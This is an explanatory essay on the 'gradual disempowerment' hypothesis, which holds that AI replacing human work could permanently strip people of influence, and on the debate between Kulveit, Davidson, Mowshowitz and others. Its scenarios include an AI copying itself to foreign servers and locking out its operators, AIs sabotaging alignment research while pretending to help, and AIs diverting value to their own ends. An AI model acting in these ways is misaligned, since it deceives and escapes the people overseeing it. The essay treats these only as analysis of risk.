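# Gradual disempowerment: is it likely, would it be bad, and does it get too little attention?

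## What gradual disempowerment means and what is disputed

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over economies, governments and cultures as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in the work that keeps those institutions going. This could happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it. For example, a firm might let an AI make its purchasing decisions because the AI buys more cheaply, and a ministry might let one draft its rules because it works faster. After enough of these changes, people could no longer steer the outcome or take the work back. Some AI safety researchers think this could end in human extinction. Others doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen at all, and a few think it may well happen but would not necessarily be bad.

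Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the idea its present name in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper defends a thesis and need not report new results. This one relies mostly on economic reasoning and historical comparison, and it covers the economy, culture and the state.

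The paper defines people as disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. The loss counts as gradual disempowerment only if it is also effectively irreversible and happens because AI replaces human participation, not because someone seizes power. The paper calls the end state an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

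In most writing on the subject, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, calling an economy aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They claim only that present economies and states serve people tolerably well, not that they are just. Aligned AIs do not guarantee an aligned economy, because every AI in a country could carry out its instructions faithfully while the economy as a whole drifted away from what anyone in the country wanted.

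### Why institutions serve people at all

A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help provide it, mostly out of self-interest, and few of them think about the person who drinks it.

That person can influence the supply chain deliberately. She can boycott a brand or pay extra for beans from growers she approves of. The baristas can strike, and voters can demand tighter rules on imports. Kulveit and colleagues call these explicit mechanisms of alignment, because people use them on purpose. But most of what keeps the coffee coming is not deliberate. Companies in the chain need workers, so they pay them, and the workers spend their pay on things they want, including coffee. This is implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. To show how much of the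 modern economy depends on this loop, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and that payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century.

Now suppose that machines grow, ship and brew the coffee. The baristas can no longer strike. The customer's boycott has less effect because her spending is a smaller part of the total, and she may not be buying coffee anyway unless she has income other than wages. The same change has weakened both kinds of alignment. The authors consider the implicit kind more important, and also easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large economy without it. They make a similar argument about states, which need taxpayers and soldiers, and about culture, which has so far needed human minds to carry it.

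The authors acknowledge that the example leaves out sources of purchasing power other than wages. People might live on shares, state payments or a universal basic income, and the coffee would then keep arriving even though nobody needed their work. It is harder to say what they would have lost in that case, and the answer depends on which of two outcomes one has in mind.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

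In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows fast and living standards may rise with it, but AI systems make a growing share of decisions and control a growing share of resources. Kulveit and colleagues compare what could happen to human culture as a whole with the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America. These peoples have better tools than ever for making and sharing traditional art, and stronger links between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

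Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs such as food, though entertainment could still be abundant. AI-run industries might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains that only humans depend on might shut down because they are no longer profitable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats even the relative form as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. That is a value judgement, and people who accept all of the economics can still reject it. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, raised this difficulty in April 2024, nine months before the paper came out. He was commenting on Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post that introduced a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. He objected that "disempowerment" covered two quite different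 futures. In one, humans get less than 1% of world income but live very well and are treated decently. In the other, AIs keep humans in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first was acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely. He said that an argument showing only that one of the two will happen can't be treated as showing that the bad one will.

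Dung replied that he could have defined the term more clearly and had mainly meant oppression or extinction. Distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment partly addresses Barnett's complaint by giving the two futures separate names. But evidence for relative disempowerment is not yet evidence for absolute disempowerment, because people's income can rise while their share of total income falls. The conclusion that people will be unable to afford food needs a further premise, for example that the price of necessities will rise faster than people's incomes, or that whoever holds power will stop honouring their property and benefits.

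Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates domination (others hold illegitimate power over you), incapacitation (you cannot build a decent life for yourself) and disenfranchisement (humans have no say in where civilisation goes). He devised these terms for a different scenario, but they also fit gradual disempowerment. Barnett's prosperous future involves disenfranchisement, or something close to it, without incapacitation, while his oppressive future involves all three.

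### How it differs from takeover and from concentrated power

Bales was writing about AI takeover, in which AIs seize control by force or deception, against human wishes. Suppose an AI that manages a country's ports has goals its makers never intended. It behaves well for years, copies itself onto foreign servers, gains control of armed drones, and then locks its operators out. This takeover has a culprit and a moment at which humans lost, and it would not have happened if the AI had been aligned.

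Power concentration means that a few people gain control over everyone else, with or without AI's help. Suppose that a president replaces the army with autonomous weapons that obey only him, and cancels the next election. The soldiers who might have refused his orders are gone. The weapons are perfectly aligned with their user, but most people have lost their influence to him.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the idea with a corporate board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice. The share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. The AI has not deceived or disobeyed anyone, and the directors still have the legal right to overrule it, but they find that they can't do so without harming the company.

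These distinctions are not always clear, because power can also concentrate slowly and lawfully. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI could amplify existing inequalities of power and then make them permanent, even if everyone's material needs are met. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) For someone who owns nothing, that future may be hard to tell from relative disempowerment. The difference is whether any human at the top still makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often concerns a small group of people gaining power, and they add the possibility that AI systems gain much of it at the expense of humans generally.

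People may also lose control without anyone else gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observe that writers on "loss of control" seldom define the term. People can lose that ability because AI disrupts the systems they rely on, even if no AI gains it. Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular, so "humanity has lost control" is an incomplete description of the president's country, where he has plenty of control and his citizens have little.

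### Forerunners

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this idea before it had its current name. His post *What failure looks like* (2019) gave two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, a "slow-rolling catastrophe", machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing what it can measure, crowding out what it can't. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, which ends in sudden breakdown. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that readers would picture a future without robot armies, when he expected AIs to end up controlling the means of force. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state and that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon. The slow decline he described was therefore a stage on the way to a takeover, whereas the decline Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no takeover at any stage.

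In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another, sell people cheap goods for a while, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. He told the story several times, changing whether managers or engineers were automated first, and it ended the same way. He argued that competitive pressure drives the process no matter who carries out each step, so fixing one company or one AI would not stop it.

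Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* extends the idea beyond AI. Assadi argues that competition can push the world into a state almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture, and finds it hard to see what could prevent this without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues quote from a 2024 paper, many modest AI-induced harms weaken society until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a collapse and could proceed through decades of record growth.

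### Three questions that people run together

Gradual disempowerment raises three questions: whether it is likely, whether it would be bad, and whether it gets too little attention. Answering one does not settle the others, though commentators often argue as if it did. Judging how likely it is means forecasting technology, markets and politics. Whether it would be bad depends on what one thinks human influence is for, and on whether the interests of AIs might count morally too. Whether it gets too little attention depends on how many people already work on the problem, whether their work can change anything, and whether it has to happen now.

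Any combination of answers to these three questions is coherent. Someone who puts the chance of gradual disempowerment at 5% may still think a handful of researchers is far too few, because the loss would be permanent. Another person may put the chance at 80% and welcome the outcome. A third may think it both likely and terrible but fund something else, because she knows of nothing that would help.

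80,000 Hours is itself "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are, though it thinks the problem potentially very important. Its profile lists four reasons for thinking the problem less pressing, and each rejects a different step:

- *It will be solved by default.* If humanity survives the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help it through this one. The objector can accept that the pressures are real, and denies that they will end in permanent loss.
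- *It won't be catastrophic unless AIs scheme.* There may be some disempowerment, but AIs that are not working against people are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. The objector accepts the early steps and rejects the last one.
- *There are no good solutions.* This leaves likelihood and badness exactly where they were. It is an objection to spending effort.
- *It would not be an existential catastrophe.* The resulting future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. The forecast stands and the valuation goes.

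These objections do not form a single case against the idea, because some of them conflict. For example, some critics expect AI advisers to solve the problem, while others think it has no solution.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the threat distinct only where it relies on intermediate misalignment, a lasting state in which AIs do not seek power but do not fully serve human interests either. He calls this perhaps plausible but is not convinced. Shulman, in his exchange with Christiano, thought such middle states unstable. Barnett, commenting in January 2025 on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

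| Position | Likely? | Bad? | More attention now? | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and catastrophic | A substantial risk | Yes, possibly to the point of extinction | Yes | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Improbable | No, or not yet shown | Can be, if it happened | Some at most | Davidson; Shulman on middle states |
| Likely but not clearly bad | Yes, in a prosperous form | Not necessarily | Not for the sake of preventing it | Barnett |
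| Real but able to wait | Possibly | Yes | Not yet | 80,000 Hours, as an objection it lists without endorsing |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because the order of the phases does not mean work on the second can start late. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* puts solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse in "Phase 1", and keeping humans in effective control of the future, or planning for a future they do not control, in "Phase 2". Humanity must succeed at Phase 1 first, but waiting to work on Phase 2 makes sense only if capable and trustworthy AI help arrives while people can still act on its advice. If the board in the 80,000 Hours example is typical, people may have the advice by then but no longer have the power to choose anything else.

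## The case that it is likely and catastrophic

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. A reader can check some of them against the present, while others are forecasts.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. (Empirical.)
2. People keep these systems aligned both explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, by being needed. (Empirical.)
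3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. (Prediction.)
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. (That such rewards exist is empirical. What AI will do about them is a prediction.)
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. (Empirical for today's institutions, a prediction for automated ones.)
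6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up disempowered and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. (A prediction, followed by a value judgement.)

Most of the forecasts contain a "may", and the "probably" in the last one applies only if the drift has already gone a long way. The claims therefore support the paper's conclusion that there is a substantial risk, but not a numerical estimate of that risk.

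The list also leaves out a premise that the rest depends on. AI has to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and people have to make the substitution. "Gradual Disempowerment" mostly assumes that AI will become such a substitute, and focuses on why people would use it.

### The economy

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the harder work around them. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both kinds of work. They follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguish technology that moves workers to new tasks from technology that replaces them.

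"Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, gives competition as the main reason to expect firms to replace people with AI. A firm that requires a person to approve every investment will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and if the AI also decides better, the cautious firm will eventually go out of business. AI is also easy to copy. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can run another copy of a trained AI for the price of the computing power. The law adds to the difference, because employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax. According to the paper, AI had few equivalent costs at the time.

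Expectations can start the process before the technology is ready. If students think AI will soon take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. Money that would have paid for training goes into AI instead, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, applied the same reasoning to investors in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects them to ask why they should fund universities and other ways of developing people when machines offer a better return.

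Many economists would object that there will always be some wage at which it pays to hire a person. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can do the work in which the machine's advantage is smallest, and both sides gain. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that employing people has drawbacks beyond the wage. Nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds for important work, even at a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. He thinks businesses will come to see adults in much the same way, and that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will look reckless. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines might eventually do a job for less than it costs to feed the person who used to do it. Any wage at which someone would still hire that person would then be too low to live on.

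Wages might give little warning of this. The paper includes a simplified model, based on simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that machines can't do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, the forecast is hard to test in time, because early wage data would look much the same if the optimists were right.

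People could lose control over economic decisions as well as wages. Firms may let AI choose whom to hire, which suppliers to use and where to invest, and shoppers may let it choose what they buy. People would then have less money and make fewer of the decisions about how to spend it.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They think of ideas as competing to spread. Some ideas, such as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses.

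Until now, both kinds have needed living people to carry them, which has limited how much harm an idea could do. A creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them or be displaced by a neighbouring group's less harmful one. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex, and that has since died out.

The limit disappears if AIs can produce ideas, pass them on and choose among them without people. An ideology hostile to human life could then keep spreading however much it harmed its human believers. The paper does not claim that any such ideology exists, and its early example of culture carried by machines is mild. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered the story, and the texts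 became training data for later AI models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, would then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

Sydney did little harm, as the paper concedes. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through public text. It is weaker evidence that culture can do without people, because people did most of the spreading, out of fascination with Sydney.

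A separate worry is that AI could invent and test new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. Societies have learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but slowly. Faster manipulation would be a danger even if every AI were trying to make things that people enjoy, since people can enjoy things that are bad for them.

People would have good reasons to accept all this. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends, and an AI tutor costs far less than a human one. Once much of a society's conversation runs through AI, anyone who refuses to use it is also left out of that conversation.

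### The state

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers helped to make European states more responsive to the people they ruled. Duvenaud gives Prussia as an example. According to an account he takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. The elites disliked this, but military competition left them little choice. Duvenaud thinks that if competition could give ordinary people more power, it could also take that power away.

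AI could make governments need people less in several ways at once. If AI firms pay most of the tax, the state has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or productive. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this with "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and can ignore much of the public. Automating the police and army could also remove a check on the state, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it begins. And if AIs draft and interpret the law, it may become so complicated that people can't use their rights without an AI to help them. Elections could continue through all of this, with politicians asking AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law says.

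In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxes are so important. He thinks the paper gives too little attention to people's ability to rebel. Dictators have often had physical control of a country, but they still needed people alive to work and fight, and had to worry about what would happen if they went too far. Mowshowitz expects that restraint to fade as machines take over the work and the fighting.

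Duvenaud thinks governments might also come to see their citizens as a threat. People who live on state payments can improve their position mainly by campaigning for larger ones. If 30 or 40% of the population had time to do this, he says, the state could not survive protests as effective as today's, so whichever party was in office would have to restrict them. Wiblin saw a tension in this, because citizens seem to be losing political power while having more means of making trouble than ever. He also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a democratic leader into a crackdown. Duvenaud answered that leaders might see the danger and coordinate to avoid it. This is the most speculative part of the political argument, because it requires citizens to be able to frighten the government without being able to stop it.

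His more basic point is that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," whether or not people protest and whoever is in charge. He would be less afraid of a government of machines that still needed people than of a government of humans that did not. This protection is very limited, since he includes the governments of the Soviet Union and Cambodia among those that operated under it.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

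Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can corrupt one another as well as correct one another. If the economy stopped serving people, voters could elect a government that taxed AI firms and shared out the money, and if AI-made culture became harmful, the state could regulate it. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI firms may have far more money to spend on such influence, and companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the biggest social media sites.

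Tobacco is an awkward example, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking. But the doctors and voters who pushed for those restrictions lived in societies that needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the next such campaign may come from people with much less bargaining power.

Fixing one part of the problem can also make another part worse. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, it gains power over citizens who depend on that income, and it has less reason to listen to them because it relies less on their taxes. Regulating AI-made culture would similarly give the government more power over what people hear. More direct democracy would give voters more control over the state, but it would also make the state more vulnerable if harmful AI-made culture had shaped what those voters wanted.

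Many of the people pushing in this direction are pursuing ordinary aims. AI companies lobby against rules that would cut their profits, governments want to keep up with their rivals, and some people who have close relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma attached to them. A country that limited AI to preserve its citizens' influence might fall behind, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least say. It therefore predicts that most limits on AI's influence will be stopgaps, and says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

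Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic about coordination. Many people think the world will never agree to pause AI development. He replies that it would be much harder to agree not to use AI once it exists, because every firm, government and individual with something to gain would have to hold back.

### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Duvenaud illustrates the limits of aligned AI with online video. People who make clickbait know what it is, and many viewers regret the time they spend on it, but a creator who switches to long educational programmes loses views. Giving every creator an aligned AI would not change that, and might just help them make better clickbait.

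Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if researchers solve alignment, meaning that he expects it if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The forecast therefore applies only if humanity gets through what he calls Phase 1, where he thinks it may well fail. Phase 2 is hard, in his view, because AI would outperform people at nearly everything by a growing margin, and he knows of no good way for people to stay in control. He thinks giving up control on good terms is possible but very hard, and that the chances of a good outcome are especially poor if people lose control by accident.

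He also thinks the paper needed to state a seventh premise, that people will increasingly stop directing the AIs they own. Suppose two investors each own a trading company run by AI. One approves every large trade, and the other tells her AI to make as much money as it can and then leaves it alone. If the AIs have better judgement than the investors, the second investor will get richer, and the first will have to copy her or drop out. Both AIs have obeyed their instructions, but neither investor is making the decisions any more. Mowshowitz doubts that a law requiring human approval would achieve much, because the approvers would know that they understood less than the AI did and that they might lose their jobs for slowing it down.

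Mowshowitz was responding partly to the economist Tyler Cowen, who called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced. Cowen pointed out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society ganged up on him, yet this hardly ever happens. He saw no reason to think that AIs would collude against humans, and considered "checks and balances forever" more likely. Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not involve collusion. Competing AIs might be worse for people than cooperating ones, because nobody could stop the competition. He added that checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys, which survive because many humans want them to.

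Cowen also asked when humans had ever been in control. Mowshowitz grants that no single group was. But human preferences, though weighted very unequally, still influenced events more than anything else did, because nobody could run a country or a company for long without people's cooperation.

Trustworthy AIs might warn everyone about all this. Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he does not claim to know whether it will be stronger than competition. He worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to avoid it, as he thinks may have happened before the First World War. He also worries that governments may not let the public have AIs that are fully on its side. A government has good reason to ban AIs that help terrorists, but it also has a motive to ban AIs that are very good at organising protests against it. It might then keep the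 fully obedient AIs for itself and leave everyone else with restricted ones.

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, has replied that leaders may accept losing control later in exchange for power now. For example, a president who is losing a war might let AI systems run the army because they can win it, even if his advisers warn that no later government will be able to take the army back. He would benefit, while most of the harm would fall on his successors. If enough leaders think this way, better forecasts will not prevent the loss of control, because these leaders already know the risk and accept it. How many leaders would make this choice depends more on the politicians than on the AI.

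Mowshowitz sees some promise in asking aligned AI for a solution to gradual disempowerment. He prefers this to relying on AI to solve alignment, because people would already have an AI they could trust. His main worry is that by then people may have done something they can't undo, such as making extremely capable AIs available to everyone.

### From lost influence to extinction

To get from disempowerment to extinction, Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, and that people need a substantial amount of the world's resources to flourish. They say this "could plausibly" end in extinction or something similar, which is a weaker claim than the one they make about disempowerment.

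Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods, excellent services and perhaps a luxury apartment each. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, runs short. If a family's income has grown fivefold by then, but the cost of the land and energy needed to feed it has grown twentyfold, the family can't afford to eat, even though it can buy more entertainment than ever. Those costs would rise so far because AI firms could make so much money from the same acre.

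People who could afford the land might still lose it to political pressure. Duvenaud imagines a small group living on an acre while the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight and power could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. He points out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need. He is also not confident that owning the machines would protect people, since British monarchs kept their titles long after they lost control of the state.

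Wiblin raised what may be the best objection to this part of the argument. The Earth is a tiny fraction of what AIs could use once they can expand into space, so they would give up almost nothing by leaving half of it to humans. He would expect people to have secured such a deal long before land ran short. Duvenaud asked who humans would make the deal with. In his analogy, a single government running the city next to a forest can decide to protect the monkeys who live there, but if nobody is in charge, someone will eventually own the plot beside the forest and want to expand. A lasting deal would therefore need some kind of global authority. Duvenaud thinks AI will make one easier to create, but he also expects human influence to shrink in the meantime, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the authority is created before humans lose their influence.

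The point of no return could come well before anyone dies. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who suggested in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. An economy that runs without people would take longer to build because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds these dates plausible. On this view, people could be healthy and getting richer for a decade or more after they had lost any chance of changing course.

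Duvenaud thinks the most likely future starts with some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, followed by something faster, such as a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI. He thinks a terrible outcome by 2100 is more likely than not, but he does not expect gradual disempowerment alone to cause it.

### The premises that carry most weight

The case does not depend on every mechanism. For instance, if Mowshowitz is right that taxation matters less than "Gradual Disempowerment" claims, automated armies could still make citizens dispensable. But the case would be much weaker if institutions served people mostly because of law, habit or goodwill, and only partly because they needed them.

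Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia and Norway, which both have large oil revenues. He says the beneficiaries in Saudi Arabia live well but have little political freedom, whereas Norway already had a strong democratic government that could commit itself to sharing the money, at least in the short and medium term. If Norway is the better guide, institutions that people set up while the state still needed their work might keep serving them afterwards. But every oil state still depends on people to staff its offices and security forces, so neither country is a real test of what happens when a state can do without them.

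The forecast also depends on competition repeatedly defeating coordination among firms, governments and eventually AIs. Duvenaud leans towards thinking that it will, because empires have always failed to lock in their values. But he calls the question of what wins at the highest level "wide open" and says nobody should take his answer very seriously. This is a large concession, because competition is the reason he gives for his pessimism.

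Extinction would also require that some basic resource run short and that nobody with power be willing to leave people even a small share of it. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting a small income forever. The argument is therefore stronger for a loss of human influence than for extinction.

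## The case that AI will be either well aligned or seize power outright

Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that trustworthy AIs might warn people in time. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses the same idea to argue against the forecast. He argues that well-aligned AIs will warn people who are about to lose control and help them keep it, while badly misaligned AIs will attempt an AI takeover. For everyone to lose influence gradually, AIs would have to stay somewhere between the two for years, which Davidson doubts would happen.

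His argument concerns the disempowerment of all humans. He accepts that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs, but he counts that as power concentration. So he asks how the people at the top would lose power too. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant governments, and that once researchers have solved alignment, those people can ask a truthful AI where their policies are leading and will have strong selfish reasons to listen. As a last resort, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed above ground, then take charge of whatever the AIs had won.

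### Why partial alignment might not last

Suppose that AIs can do research as well as the best humans, and that they don't seek power but do cut corners when they expect to get away with it. Davidson points out that companies could put millions of these AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Gradual disempowerment takes years, so the AIs would have plenty of time for this work.

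If AIs are aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment, the next generation will be better aligned and will do better alignment work. This repeats with each generation until AIs serve people well.

If the AIs make little progress, they may be sabotaging the work while pretending to help, which would mean they have hidden goals and people face a takeover after all. Or they may be doing whatever earns a good rating, whether or not the result works. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, because an AI that aims only for a good rating has no reason to hide the evidence afterwards or obstruct better oversight. People would then try to correct the AIs, and would either succeed or end up with ones that do seek power.

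He therefore expects "two basins of attraction", with AI tending to end up either well aligned or seizing power. But he allows that partial misalignment might persist, or that researchers might learn how to align AI and companies might not use what they learned.

Krueger expects companies to do that. He thinks the safest AIs will perform much worse than the alternatives, a gap that researchers often call the alignment tax. For example, a shipping company's AI might take a day to agree a contract because it checks what the owner wants, while a rival's less careful AI takes a minute. The company knows how to keep its AI aligned, but it would lose too much business if it did. If Krueger is right, the number of AIs working on alignment matters less than Davidson supposes. However, those AIs could also work on narrowing the performance gap, so Krueger's argument requires the gap to stay large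 despite their efforts.

### Whether something faster would come first

Even defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect the process to be slow, because firms, armies and ministries have to reorganise around AI. A powerful AI with hidden goals would not have to wait for this and could strike as soon as it expected to win. Alignment might also improve quickly. One commenter on an effective altruism forum expects any middle state, in which AI is neither well aligned nor in control, to resolve "quite rapidly" into either a takeover or AIs that serve their owners almost perfectly. The same commenter thinks most people may well end up dead or disempowered, but not through gradual disempowerment.

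Some of the paper's defenders expect alignment to improve little by little, with people checking the results for decades. But continuous progress can still take only a few months or years, so it does not guarantee a long middle period.

If Duvenaud is right that a coup or a takeover would follow a period of gradual disempowerment, that period would make either one easier and more dangerous. An AI that seized a country today would need people to run its power stations, so it would have to keep many of them alive. Someone discussing Davidson's post similarly argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still needed people. Davidson could accept this, since he thinks gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at takeover and power concentration, but it means that a takeover is not simply an alternative to gradual disempowerment.

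### Aligned to whom, and in what sense

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, and handles conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't terrible, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without any misalignment. If it means that an AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that it can't. Davidson disagreed about the weaker definition. He is much less worried about what AIs aligned in that sense might gradually lead to than about AIs that seek power.

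The definition also leaves open whose wishes an AI follows. Kulveit expects many AIs to serve institutions. If a government's AIs are aligned to the state as a whole, he thinks officials will come to rubber-stamp the AIs' decisions. If they are aligned to the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people.

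A critic made the same argument in another forum discussion of the paper, using the term "single-single alignment" for one AI aligned to one person. The critic argued that people with such AIs would ask them whether a new way of running a company or a ministry would disempower them, and would choose something else if so. Shareholders, on this view, don't want to be dead or powerless, and they can vote. The critic could imagine powerful people deceiving everyone else to grab power, but couldn't imagine them losing their own power because they had never asked their AIs for advice.

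Kulveit thought this exaggerated how much control powerful people have now. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they are supposed to direct, and get money, status and some power in return. He also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AIs to individual users. To show what might happen instead, he imagined someone asking an AI how to stop gradual disempowerment. The AI answers that this would take a massive reform of the government, but that it can't help because its overseers are loyal to the government. It offers mental health advice instead.

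Anthropic researchers have some evidence that alignment can suffer when AIs work together. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. States differ from teams of AI agents, but a company could apparently test each of its AIs separately and still be surprised by what they did together.

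A defender of the paper then used a hypothetical to try to show that competition would remove people from power even if every AI obeyed. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the team's human members must stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

The critic replied that team B could give a better instruction. It could tell its AI to compete just as hard as team A's and let the humans decide later what to do with the winnings. Feeding the humans in the meantime would cost very little. The critic put rough numbers on this, supposing that team B starts anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that the winner takes everything:

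- If researchers have solved alignment, team B gives up almost nothing and wins close to half the time.
- If they haven't, team B pauses for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. It can then win only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

A fall from one half to one sixth is severe, but the critic thinks team B takes this loss only once, and that if it fails, it fails because it could not align its AI. The defender expects the choice to recur. An AI might truthfully tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might agree. If owners took that gamble seven times at the same odds, the chance that every successor was aligned would be less than 50%. This makes the defender's pessimism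 easier to understand, but it doesn't refute Davidson, because a gamble that went badly enough would lead to a takeover.

### Davidson's strongest version of the threat

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment he could. He assumed that researchers had stopped AIs from seeking power but had not got them to serve people fully.

In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI, and hundreds of others adapt and sell it. These AIs pursue their own aims when they can get away with it, but they are so productive that anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People find reasons to accept this, such as that they have no right to judge an AI for wanting to make paperclips. They also stop caring much about what will happen in twenty years. Most customers prefer AIs that play down the problem, and they treat warnings from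 people with more truthful AIs as personal attacks. Developers do less and less research into what people are losing, because the results make them look bad.

Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AIs that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own ends and return the tiny remainder to their owners. A few sensible investors keep some influence, but they have to use these AIs too, and their numbers shrink. This need not kill anyone, but humanity loses nearly everything it could have done with the resources of the universe.

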